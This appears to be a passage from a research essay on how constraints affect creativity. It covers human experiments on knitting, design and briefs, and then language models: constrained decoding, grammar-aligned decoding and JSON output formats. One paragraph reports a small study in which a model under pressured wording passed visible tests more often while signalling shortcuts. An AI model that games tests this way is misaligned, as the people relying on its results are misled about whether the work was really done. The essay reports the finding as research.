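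In the best-known consumer study of this kind, *Designing the Solution* (Moreau and Dahl, 2005), participants designed a toy. Some chose five shapes to work with, while others received five at random. Participants kept written logs as they worked. According to an article from the Rotman School of Management, the logs show that the constrained participants began with the shapes rather than with common toys, and wondered what they could make that would use a cylinder, a pyramid, a handle, a cross and a thin pole. Judges rated their designs as more innovative.

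The logs make this study especially valuable because they show that people worked differently as well as producing different results. But the design leaves some doubt about which constraint caused the benefit. *Focus! Creative Success Is Enjoyed Through Restricted Choice* (Sellier and Dahl, 2011) attributes it to combining restricted inputs with a requirement to use particular ones. A required cylinder prompts people in the same way as a required frog. Participants who received their shapes at random also lost control over the choice, which is a separate change from having fewer shapes to choose from.

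Moreau and Dahl also found that restricted inputs encouraged more creative thinking only if people were not under significant time pressure. This fits the proposed mechanism, since someone who cannot take the familiar route needs time to find another. It also suggests a risk for agents, although the experiment did not involve any. A builder who withholds the usual tool and also sets a low cap on turns may block the familiar solution without leaving the agent enough turns to find a new one.

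### Six colours or twelve

In Sellier and Dahl's experiments, participants chose freely from the materials on offer, and only the number of options varied. The researchers gave 76 recreational knitters a week to make a scarf for a three-year-old girl. Each knitter picked 12 small skeins of yarn from either six or twelve colours. The researchers classed those who could knit cables, a twisted pattern, as experienced. Two creative knitwear professionals rated the scarves out of ten without being told how many colours each knitter had been offered.

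| Professionals' average rating | Six colours | Twelve colours |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced knitters | 7.67 | 5.56 |
| Inexperienced knitters | 4.53 | 4.69 |

The experienced knitters made considerably more creative scarves with fewer colours, while the inexperienced ones did about equally well with either selection. The setup closely matches the logical argument for suppression. Six colours allow 6,188 different selections of 12 skeins, and twelve colours allow 1,352,078, including all 6,188. The experienced knitters with twelve colours did worse even though they could have made any scarf that the others made.

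The professionals also scored novelty separately from usefulness. Experienced knitters' scarves averaged 5.50 for novelty with six colours and 4.45 with twelve, and were about equally useful either way. That would be close to a gain in useful novelty, but the novelty result is less certain than it looks. The paper reports a t value of 3.80 for both this difference and the difference in overall creativity, which is twice as large. The spread of the scores suggests that the correct t value for novelty is nearer 2, so chance is harder to rule out.

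The six colours were also the shop's bestsellers, so they may have been nicer to work with. A second experiment avoided this problem by choosing the smaller selection at random for each person. Fifty-nine people with craft experience had ten minutes to draw a Christmas tree ornament using either six shapes or twenty. While they worked, some had to remember a two-digit number and others had the harder task of remembering an eight-digit number. With the two-digit number, ornaments from six shapes averaged 5.18 out of seven for creativity and those from twenty averaged 3.98. With the eight-digit number, the advantage disappeared (3.93 for six shapes and 4.32 for twenty). Sellier and Dahl conclude that a smaller choice helps experienced people concentrate on a few promising ideas, but not when something else is taking up their attention.

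Sellier and Dahl also argue that the benefit came through enjoyment. Experienced knitters enjoyed the week more with six colours and reported less struggle with the number of possible designs. But they note that in earlier research, constrained people produced more creative work while enjoying it less, so enjoyment is unlikely to be essential. If it were the whole explanation, there would be little reason to expect the same benefit in a language model. The difficulty of searching through too many options, however, could also affect an agent with a long list of tools.

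The knitters, whatever their experience, rated their own scarves as more creative when they had twelve colours, but the professionals on average preferred the scarves made from six. People who feel limited may therefore judge poorly whether the limit has hurt their work.

Six colours is still not a tight constraint. Sellier and Dahl call it a "moderate" choice, and it left thousands of possible selections before anyone chose a stitch or a pattern. They did not ask anyone to knit from two colours or follow a set pattern. Their experiments are good evidence that experienced people can have too many options, but they do not show how tight a restriction can get before it does harm.

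## The case that the amount and kind of constraint decide

On the third view, a constraint helps up to a point and then starts to do harm, and the other two camps are each right about the constraints they studied. A mild limit moves people off the usual answer, while a severe one leaves them too little to work with. How tight a limit can be before it does harm depends on what it restricts. Finding that point requires testing at least three levels of the same constraint.

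### The inverted U

Acar and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory. They propose that creativity and innovation rise as constraints go from absent to moderate, then fall as constraints tighten further, forming an upside-down U. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed. A researcher who compares no limit with a mild one will see a gain, and one who compares a mild limit with a severe one will see a loss. If the two levels lie on opposite sides of the peak, the researcher may see no difference.

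They describe three routes by which constraints take effect. The motivational route is people's willingness to experiment and take risks. Managers with plenty of spare money can grow complacent, and they may see a tighter budget as a challenge, but a very tight one discourages them from taking risks. The cognitive route is how people search for and combine ideas. A requirement on the result can move people off Ward's path of least resistance, but a very strict one leaves too few elements to combine. The social route is how people deal with one another. In one study the review cites, a norm of political correctness helped groups produce creative ideas because members were more certain how to behave. But too many rules prevent the chance conversations that often start new ideas.

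The evidence for the curve itself is thinner than a review of 145 studies might suggest.

| Class of constraint | Proposed routes | Where researchers had found a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Input | motivational, cognitive | firms' spare resources and innovation; time pressure and employees' creativity; time limits in product development and market performance |
| Process | social, motivational | formal planning and the creativity of marketing programmes |
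| Output | motivational, cognitive | qualitative case studies of engineering design and research teams |

Acar and colleagues name about seven studies that measured both a rise and then a fall in creativity as constraints tightened, nearly all of them on input constraints. For the rest, they combined studies that found a rise with others that found a fall. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but the studies share no scale, so nobody can tell whether a firm short of cash is more constrained than a student with a deadline. The review also reverses Sellier and Dahl's finding, presumably by mistake, by attributing the gain in creativity to a larger supply of materials.

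Another problem with the theory is that its peak can move. Constraints are supposed to start hurting radical projects sooner than modest improvements, and people who see a limit as an attempt to control them sooner than people who see it as a challenge. Both claims are plausible, but if the peak can be anywhere, almost any result will fit on one side or the other. The theory can be tested only if someone predicts where the peak will be, or measures several levels of one constraint in one task.

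### Four versions of one brief

Joyce (2009), in *The Blank Page*, did the latter. She gave 239 students at Berkeley 40 minutes to research and propose a new health product that would cost no more than ten dollars to make. The briefs differed only in how much they narrowed the subject. Five judges, who did not know which brief each student had received, rated the proposals, and the students reported how interesting and enjoyable they found the task.

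| The brief | Average creativity | Average motivation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Any health issue | 3.39 | 2.03 |
| One of five listed topics, student's choice | 3.73 | 2.04 |
| One of three listed topics, student's choice | 3.92 | 1.74 |
| One assigned topic | 3.36 | 1.77 |

The two middle groups were more creative than the two outer ones, with a gap of about half a standard deviation between the best and worst averages. Students who could address any health issue enjoyed the task as much as anyone, yet their proposals were about as uncreative as those of students with an assigned topic. Joyce found that neither motivation nor the way students divided their time between research and writing explained the curve. By elimination, this suggests the cognitive route, although a direct measure of how students searched for ideas would be more convincing.

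The fall at the end of the curve is harder to interpret than the rise. Students offered three topics could pick one they already had an idea about, but students assigned a single topic could not. The second group's proposals may have been worse because they had no choice of topic, rather than because the topic was narrower.

An assigned topic is also a loose limit by most standards. A student told to address stress could still propose any cheap product related to it. Haught-Tromp's required nouns were a much tighter limit, yet they improved the rhymes. If tightness were a single quantity, they should have made the rhymes much worse. The two experiments make more sense together if the kind of constraint matters at least as much as the amount.

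Joyce also followed 43 teams of graduate students who spent a semester developing products. How much teams constrained their projects early in the course predicted how creative their proposals seemed to industry experts more than ten weeks later. This is closer to real work, but the teams chose their own limits, so teams that understood their project better may simply have been able to define it sooner.

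The source of a limit may matter too. Herrmann, Goldschmidt and Miron-Spektor (2018), in *The Ins and Outs of the Constraint-Creativity Relationship*, asked 62 engineering students in Israel to sketch toys made from Finke's simple parts. Some could use at most four parts. Among the 93 sketches that used exactly four, those drawn under the limit scored about 0.75 points lower for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those whose designers chose to use four. However, the researchers looked for this difference only after their main comparison found nothing, and sketches with one, two or three parts showed no such gap.

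### Budgets and timing

A limit on money leaves more freedom than a limit on materials. Scopelliti, Cillo and colleagues (2014), in *How Do Financial Constraints Affect Creativity?*, use the example of cooking, where someone with a fixed set of ingredients has to use those, while someone with a small budget can still decide what to buy. In four experiments, they found that people with a limited budget designed more creative products than people with no budget limit, while using fewer inputs and spending less. Their designs were as creative as those of people with restricted inputs, but cheaper. The benefit was greater for people who tend to seek out novelty, including when the task was to repair an existing product.

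Moreau and Dahl's participants started from their shapes, but Scopelliti and colleagues found that people on a budget started with an idea and fitted it to what they could afford. If both approaches lead to equally creative results, starting from unfamiliar parts is only one way for a constraint to help. For an agent, the corresponding choice is between a short list of tools and a spending cap that leaves every tool available.

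Acar and colleagues listed timing as an open question. In *Timing is everything* (2018), about 300 undergraduates developed a proposal for a restaurant while researchers varied the type, number and timing of the constraints. Constraints that came before students had identified the problem improved the final proposals. Constraints also helped students evaluate their ideas. *The Balancing Act* describes a similar study in which participants designed a marketing campaign for a college football team while experimenters introduced and removed constraints. Constraints seemed to help when they were introduced early in the search for ideas and to hurt when there were too many.

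Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a limit is introduced. One group had no limit on the number of parts, another had a maximum of four from the start, and a third learned of the maximum after five of its ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in novelty or usefulness, but with only about 20 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

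The restaurant students knew from the start that they were planning a restaurant, so the benefit of early constraints need not conflict with Finke's finding that it helps to learn the goal late. It may help to learn the limits early and the goal late, though none of the experiments here tested both together. For someone building an agent, the useful advice is to state the limits before the agent has settled on a solution.

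### Pooling the experiments

The meta-analysis *[Re]thinking outside the box* (2022) pooled 111 published and unpublished studies of constraints and found a significant positive relationship with creativity. This counts against the claim that constraints are generally harmful, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large, because a statistically significant effect can be small. It is also possible that mild constraints help creativity while severe ones harm it. Experimenters rarely impose severe constraints on volunteers, so a pool of mostly mild ones would show a positive average even if severe ones were damaging.

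The same analysis also provides some evidence against the third view. The relationship varied substantially with the type of constraint, but also with the study's design, its funding, and how the researchers defined and measured creativity. The researchers concluded that the type of constraint matters less than people usually assume, and that differences in method better explain the conflicting findings. Someone who thinks the kind of constraint is decisive can reply that these types are too broad. A ban on the usual answer and a ban on an irrelevant one are both output constraints, but only the first should push anyone towards novelty. That reply is reasonable, but testing it requires studies that sort constraints by what they exclude.

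Research on stress shows differences in kind more clearly. *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) pooled 76 experiments. People who expected mild evaluation were more creative than people in control groups, and people under strong evaluation were less creative. But the less control people had over the situation, the less creative they were.

Huang and Yu's newer analysis, *The double-edged sword of stress* (2025), casts doubt on the rising half of the evaluation curve. It found that mild social evaluation raised creativity only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, while severe evaluation clearly lowered it. Across all the stressors studied, creativity fell by 0.20 standard deviations. For time pressure and physical stress together, it fell by 0.45. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people working without such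 stress would outscore the average person working under it.

The result for time pressure also fits poorly with the inverted U. One possible reason is that some of the curves Acar and colleagues cite come from employees who reported how much time pressure they felt, and whose deadlines and projects were not randomly assigned. People with demanding, interesting work may feel moderately pressed and also have more chances to be creative, in which case the pressure itself has little effect. Deadlines may also be harsher in laboratories than in offices.

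Like Amabile's experiments, these findings concern how people react to constraints more than which options the constraints leave them. They are therefore much more informative about the motivational route than about what happens when someone withholds a tool or rules out a method.

All these averages are probably somewhat too high or too neat, because journals prefer striking results. In a neighbouring field, Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) pooled 169 studies of courses meant to make people more creative (*The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*). Correcting for this publication bias cut the average benefit by roughly 40 to 45 per cent, from 0.53 standard deviations to between 0.29 and 0.32.

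Small studies make the problem worse because they tend to detect an effect only when chance has exaggerated it, and journals find their null results unconvincing. The greeting-card, knitting and ornament experiments were all small, so their effects could well shrink in the same way. Including unpublished work, as the analysis of constraints did, reduces the bias but does not remove it. Of the 169 training studies, 48 were unpublished, but the uncorrected average was still much higher than the corrected ones.

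### Which routes apply to language models

The social route depends on colleagues, so it does not apply to an agent working alone. It is less clear whether the motivational route applies. A language model has no known counterpart to the motivation people lose when someone watches them, but its work can change with wording that would affect a person's motivation.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, added short statements to the start of tasks in areas such as programming and creative writing. For example, they told the model that the task was probably too difficult for it and that there was "no point in trying hard". Across five models, including GPT-4o, statements that a task was futile or meaningless led to shorter answers, which another language model rated lower in effort and quality. Offering rewards or threatening punishment had no consistent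 benefit. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, likewise found that threats and tips made no meaningful difference on difficult benchmarks.

Instruction-following can explain this pattern without anything like motivation. Models learn in training to follow instructions, and telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is much like instructing it to do less. An offer of a thousand dollars contains no comparable instruction.

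Pressure can also change how a model tries to succeed. *Under Pressure* (2026) tested a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) on four tasks. The model passed all the visible tests in 1 of 20 runs with calm wording and in 8 under pressure. But wording that signalled a shortcut appeared in 11 of the runs under pressure and in none of the calm ones. Twenty runs of such a small model are weak evidence about deployed agents, but they are a reason to keep urgent language out of a prompt when testing a restriction on tools. This is easy, since a builder can remove a tool from an agent's list without explaining why.

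The cognitive route has the clearest counterpart in AI agents. Models favour usual answers, as people do, and a constraint that excludes the usual answer forces both to produce something else. Joyce's results strengthen the analogy a little, because the curve she found did not depend on motivation. A curve can also arise without any psychological cause, when failures are included in the average. In *Limited Imagination* (2024), people writing sentences under tight limits on initial letters succeeded less often, but judges found the successful sentences more creative. Suppose that loose, moderate and tight limits give novelty scores of 3, 5 and 7 among the successes, and success rates of 95, 85 and 30 per cent. If failures count as zero, the averages are 2.85, 4.25 and 2.1, a curve that an agent could also show.

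There is some direct evidence that the kind of constraint matters for models. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) compared requests for a drug-like molecule with requests that added further requirements, such as being easy to synthesise or able to pass from the gut into the blood. Models succeeded more often with several requirements than with drug-likeness alone, even though each added requirement can rule out molecules. This is probably because the properties tend to occur together, so a requirement that was easier for models led them towards molecules that also met the harder one. The gain is in usefulness, not necessarily in novelty, and it would presumably disappear if the requirements conflicted.

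The same limit can also affect models differently. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which large models did worse than small ones. Requiring brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1. On a set of yes-or-no questions, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models. Even a minor style rule can reduce variety. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), a prompt that banned titles and colons produced less varied ideas than any of the other prompts.

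Too many constraints do seem to harm models' work, though perhaps not in the same way as people's. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) combined up to 12 of 36 requirements, such as a set number of words or sentences. Compliance generally declined as the number grew, although models still met some requirements more than 80 per cent of the time with eight or more in force. An overconstrained person may produce something dull that obeys every rule, while an overconstrained model may break a rule without flagging it, in which case the result isn't useful novelty even when it is original.

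The case against the analogy is that people and models both prefer familiar answers, but for different reasons. People find it easier to remember a familiar solution than to invent one. A model does about the same amount of computation for a likely token as for an unlikely one, so choosing the common word saves no computation. Its preference comes from the probabilities it learned in training. A remedy that works by making people think longer might therefore do nothing for a model.

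The creativity researcher Medeiros argues that constraints affect creativity through how people perceive them, and that her field has looked too hard for a direct effect. If she is right, much of the human evidence reflects whether people felt challenged or controlled, and little of it will transfer to AI agents. Haught-Tromp's students also seemed to carry a technique from the constrained rhymes into the later ones, but a model's weights do not change while an agent works. Anything the agent gains from a constraint will be lost when the run ends unless the agent or the harness saves it as text.

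The analogy between people and AI agents is weakest for constraints on method. Acar and colleagues found no research on whether these constraints affect how people search for ideas. The studies they did find concerned motivation and cooperation, the mechanisms least relevant to a single agent. Builders can therefore get some guidance from human studies on limiting materials or specifying results, but very little on whether to prescribe the steps.

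## What removing options does to a model's chance of a good answer

The effect of removing a language model's options is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model proposing repairs to a login page gives its usual answer with probability 0.70, a new answer that works with probability 0.05, and a useless answer with probability 0.25. If a constraint removes some of these answers and the rest keep their relative odds, the probabilities change as follows.

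| Constraint | Usual answer | New and useful | Useless | At least one new and useful answer in 20 separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Excludes useless answers | 0.93 | 0.067 | 0 | 75% |
| Bans the usual answer | 0 | 0.167 | 0.83 | 97% |
| Allows only the usual answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If a constraint removes answers with a total probability of r but keeps the new answer, the new answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.05 / (1 − r). The number of answers removed makes no difference. There may be thousands of useless repairs, but their combined probability is only a quarter, so removing all of them helps the new answer less than banning just the usual answer.

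However, the ban lowers the chance that any one answer works from 0.75 to 0.17, because five in six of the remaining answers are useless. A user who accepts the first repair would be much worse off. The ban helps only if an evaluator, such as the tests in the login repair, can pick out the answers that work. A builder could do better by removing the useless answers as well, but anyone able to write that constraint would already know the new answer.

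### When blocking tokens cannot hurt

Constrained decoding removes options one token at a time. If the model gives token t the probability P(t) at some step, constrained decoding draws it with probability

Q(t) = P(t) / Z if the constraint allows t, and 0 if it does not

where Z is the total probability of all the tokens allowed at that step. For a whole answer y that the constraint allows, these steps multiply to

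Q(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

with one Z for each of the answer's T tokens. No Z is greater than 1, so Q(y) cannot be smaller than P(y).

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) state a theorem that blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely if the constraint allows that answer. The theorem assumes that the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written stay fixed. Blocking makes the right answer more likely whenever it removes a wrong token that the model might have chosen on the way.

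In one example, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Its reasoning correctly listed a, a, d and y, but it then answered "aaday". When the constraint required exactly four letters, the model answered "aady".

The theorem assumes that the constraint allows the right answer, and even careful developers can break that assumption by accident. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of marker lines that tell a program to display the text between them as code. A schema that doesn't allow the fence blocks every answer that begins with one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the developer would have accepted those answers.

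The dispute over useful novelty is about whether a constraint allows the right answer. The organisers of a mathematics competition can promise that every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 because they know the answers, but nobody can promise that a constraint allows a repair no one has thought of. The argument from unforeseen solutions is about such repairs, so a theorem that assumes the right answer survives the constraint cannot refute it.

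The theorem also concerns one particular answer, while a design task may have several good ones. Suppose the 0.05 in the login example covers two new repairs, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. A constraint removes all the useless answers but also removes the first repair. The probability of the second rises from 0.02 to about 0.028, as the theorem predicts. But the total chance of a new and useful answer falls from 0.05 to 0.028, and the chance of finding at least one in 20 runs falls from 64 to 43 per cent.

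Constraints on reasoning need separate treatment, because the reasoning is no longer fixed. Nguyen and colleagues set out three cases:

- The constraint excludes all the good reasoning and the right answer, so the model cannot succeed.
- The constraint allows only good reasoning that leads to the right answer, so the model cannot fail.
- The constraint allows some good reasoning and some bad, so it may help or hurt.

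They call the last of these the practical case, and their own experiment fits it. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped but made one model worse on competition problems. A fixed workflow for an agent will nearly always fall into this case too, because to guarantee success its designer would have to know which reasoning leads to the solution, and nobody knows that yet for a new solution.

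### How blocking changes the mix of answers

Constrained decoding cannot make an allowed answer less likely, but it can greatly change that answer's share of the valid outputs. Suppose a model starts its output with the token a 90 per cent of the time and b 10 per cent of the time. Only one per cent of what it would write after a is valid, while everything it would write after b is valid.

| Output | Model left alone | Model left alone, valid outputs only | Constrained decoding |
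|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, starts with a | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.90 |
| Valid, starts with b | 0.10 | 0.917 | 0.10 |
| Invalid | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |

Among the valid outputs the model would write without constraints, about 8 per cent start with *a*. Constrained decoding raises that share to 90 per cent. It blocks neither token at the first step, because each can lead to a valid output. Once the model has chosen *a*, the software blocks the continuations the model would have written 99 per cent of the time, and forces it to choose from the rest. The probability of an output starting with *b* stays at 10 per cent, which the theorem permits.

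How much this matters depends on what the builder would otherwise do. The builder could let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again. Then b would start 92 per cent of the accepted outputs, though each would take about nine attempts. If b leads to the useful new solution and the agent submits its first valid output, constrained decoding makes the agent much less likely to submit that solution. If the agent makes 20 attempts and an evaluator checks them all, the chance of finding b is 88 per cent with or without the constraint.

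The forced outputs after "a" could also be mistaken for novelty. They might score well on a measure of rarity, but they are unusual because the software has blocked nearly everything the model was likely to write.

### Restoring the model's own odds

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show the same distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and it produced one about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid, that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under constrained decoding, only 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1. The model often started with 0, after which it could only write 00000, which was valid but didn't end in 1.

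The correct weight for each token is what Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality, the probability that the unconstrained model would complete the text validly after that token. Multiplying each token's probability by this weight gives the model's own odds among valid outputs. In the example with a and b, the products are 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1, which give shares of about 8 and 92 per cent. Constrained decoding in effect sets the weight to 1 whenever any valid completion exists, however unlikely.

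Computing the factor exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so the ASAp algorithm estimates it from its earlier outputs. It begins as ordinary constrained decoding. After each output, it works backwards from the last token, using the probability that the blocked tokens held to lower its estimates for the text that led to them. The estimates never fall below the true values and eventually converge on them. In the example, if the invalid continuations show up at the next token, a single output starting with "a" is enough to correct the first choice.

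Their tests on real tasks gave mixed results. They ran Mistral-7B, another open model, 2,000 times on each of 36 tasks, most of which required short programs that met a formal specification. On programs that manipulate bits, ASAp produced correct answers 38 per cent more often than ordinary constrained decoding. On the text-manipulation tasks that both methods could solve, it produced correct answers 73 per cent less often. Results on individual tasks varied even more. ASAp solved a task about combining names in 1,588 of its 2,000 attempts, while ordinary constrained decoding solved it in 12. On a task about initials, ASAp succeeded 69 times and ordinary constrained decoding 363 times.

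ASAp converged slowly on the initials task. More generally, matching the model's own probabilities more closely helps only if the model gives good answers high probability. This is a limitation for novelty, because grammar-aligned decoding can recover a new solution that the grammar made less likely, but it doesn't change the model's own bias toward usual answers.

ASAp is also slow and can take thousands of samples to start converging (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a correction that needs less computation. They let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and record which ones are valid. They then train a small predictor to estimate how likely each next token is to lead to a valid output, given the current position in the grammar. The software uses these predictions to adjust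 each token's probability during generation.

On 12 of 14 grammars for bit-manipulating programs, one version of the predictor matched the model's own odds at least as closely as ordinary constrained decoding did. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for ordinary constrained decoding and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar, so it had little chance to converge. They did not measure whether the programs were correct.

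### The projection tax and free drafts

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the same Z as Nguyen and colleagues but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. At each step, constrained decoding departs from the model's own distribution by log(1/Z), measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call the sum of these departures over all steps, averaged over outputs, the "projection tax".

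In the example with a and b, the first token adds nothing to the tax, because the constraint allows both. After a, the tax is log 100, or about 4.6, so the average is about 4.1. The tax is at least log(1/0.109), or about 2.2, for any method that produces only valid outputs, and it would be exactly that for perfect grammar-aligned decoding. Nearly half the average tax therefore comes from blocking tokens without looking ahead.

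The theorem and the tax are compatible. Suppose a schema requires every answer to start with an opening brace, and the model would otherwise start only one answer in a thousand that way. Forcing the brace multiplies the probability of every valid answer by a thousand, so the theorem holds and their relative odds stay the same. But the model may be worse at solving the problem after an opening brace than after a sentence of prose. The theorem doesn't account for this loss, because it compares the probability of an answer under the constraint with the tiny probability that the model would have given the same answer in the same format without it.

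Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. A model that had to reply with a JSON object containing only the answer gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. Their remedy is to let the model write a draft without constraints, then add the draft to the prompt and use constrained decoding to produce the structured answer. With the draft, the model gave the correct answer, 14. The draft also makes the model more likely to produce the required brackets and field names, so the constraint changes its output less.

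They tested this on six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The percentages of correct answers on 500 competition-style mathematics problems were as follows.

| Parameters | Free draft alone | Constrained decoding | Draft, then constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
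| 8 billion | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Drafting first helped every model, but no model's final answers were as accurate as its free drafts. In the four models with reported figures, the second stage kept 73 to 84 per cent of correct drafts correct and fixed at most 3.3 per cent of wrong ones. Part of the gain came from the extra text. When the two methods each had 600 tokens in total, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 3 points from drafting instead of 23.

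The schema for these problems had a field for working steps, so a lack of space for reasoning cannot fully explain the drop in scores. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while adding constrained decoding lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues therefore blame the blocking of tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues blame differences in prompts and formats.

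Tightening the schema also seemed to reduce accuracy. When the answer to a school arithmetic problem had to be an integer instead of any string, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in one model and by 18.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger drop is doubtful because it is measured from 81.58 per cent, which is the 7-billion-parameter model's figure in the main results. The 3-billion-parameter model's figure there is 73.24 per cent, which would make the drop about 10 points.

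Writing a free draft first may help useful novelty because an unfamiliar idea can appear before the schema applies. The idea can still be lost in the second stage if the schema has no place for it, just as the schema for sales emails had no field for a condition on the demonstration. It can also be lost when choosing between several drafts. One rule that Reddy and colleagues propose is to keep the draft whose structured version needs the least forcing, which could favour ideas that already fit the schema. Majority voting worked better in their tests, scoring 50.0 against 47.0 per cent on one model and 39.4 against 35.2 on another. That makes sense for mathematics, where correct drafts should agree. But a majority vote picks the most common answer, so a builder looking for new solutions would need an evaluator that judges each draft on its merits.

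### Room to work out the answer

A grammar can allow the right answer and still stop a model from finding it. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. It can tackle longer problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but it can't do this if the grammar allows only a final answer.

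One example is deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. The answer is yes or no, so a strict grammar allows only one token. Earlier work had shown that a circuit whose depth does not grow with the input can compute anything such a model computes for one token. So a model of this kind, limited to one token, cannot solve the problem for networks of every size unless two classes of problem that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same. With enough tokens for intermediate steps, a suitable model can carry out any step-by-step computation, using one token per step.

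This kind of suppression differs from losing a good answer, since both yes and no remain available. It also shows why Nguyen and colleagues had to hold the reasoning fixed. Their theorem covers the final step, but not a constraint that stops the model from writing out its reasoning. The loss may well be greater for new solutions than for familiar ones, because a model can often recall a familiar solution without working it out.

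The remedy is to extend the grammar so that free reasoning can come before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues ask the model to put formal expressions between double angle brackets. The software applies the grammar only inside the brackets and lets the model write freely elsewhere. In one problem about the cost of hiring a vehicle, a model restricted to the final expression gave a valid but wrong formula. With free reasoning and no grammar, it made a syntax error. With free reasoning and the grammar applied inside the brackets, it gave a correct formula.

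Nine models were tested on word problems that required a formula. When they answered without reasoning, restricting their output to a grammar changed accuracy by only −1 to +5 points. Every model did best when it switched between free reasoning and the grammar, scoring 2 to 10 points higher than with unconstrained reasoning. On a second task, translating statements into formal logic, the grammar already allowed reasoning in comments, and ordinary constrained decoding beat unconstrained reasoning by 0.5 to 9 points on all three models tested. Both results suggest that having no room to write out reasoning does more harm than the blocked options themselves.

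Reddy and colleagues found a less favourable result with a small model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 63.2 to 51.2 per cent when constrained decoding was applied only to its final answer. When a second model used the small model's output as a draft, accuracy was 62.6 per cent. The second model may have been better at filling in the schema, so the comparison does not show that blocking tokens was the only cause of the drop.

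The proof in *CRANE* covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs. It does not apply to a schema with a free-text field of unlimited length, where the model can reason if the field comes before the answer. It also does not apply to an agent that reasons freely between tool calls and has to follow a schema only in its final reply.

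## Whether a required output format makes answers worse

Letting an agent reason before its final reply avoids the limit that Banerjee and colleagues proved, but many systems require JSON from the first word. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much this lowers accuracy. Their results range from clear gains to the loss of most correct answers, depending on the model, the task and the scoring.

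### The dispute of 2024

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on the same problems under progressively looser format rules. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that makes a model reply in JSON. The next was an ordinary request to use a format. The loosest had the model answer in plain language and then convert its own answer to the required format. Looser rules generally produced better answers on three reasoning tasks: school arithmetic, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them.

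For arithmetic, they also varied how much the format request specified. One version asked only for JSON, and another also fixed the fields.

| Correct answers in arithmetic (%) | Plain text | JSON, any fields | JSON, fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

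Asking for JSON barely lowered the scores of three of the four models, but fixing the fields greatly lowered the scores of three of them. Claude 3 Haiku's score probably overstates the harm to its reasoning, because software could not parse 60 per cent of its JSON on these problems. But GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about a third of its correct answers even though its JSON almost always parsed.

On classification tasks, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses in JSON mode, and JSON mode was competitive on the other tasks. Tam and colleagues suspect that it helped by narrowing the possible answers.

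They also noticed that on the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer before the reasoning. This weakens their strictest test, because the model had to answer before it had worked anything out. The low score therefore partly reflects the order of two fields, which a developer could swap.

That November, .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software, published Will Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt showed that the plain-language and JSON prompts were not equivalent. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B had scored below 10 per cent in JSON mode and about 70 per cent in plain language. But the JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and found that the same model scored slightly higher with structured output than without it, by 78 to 77 per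 cent on arithmetic, 77 to 73 on last letters and 44 to 41 on swapped objects.

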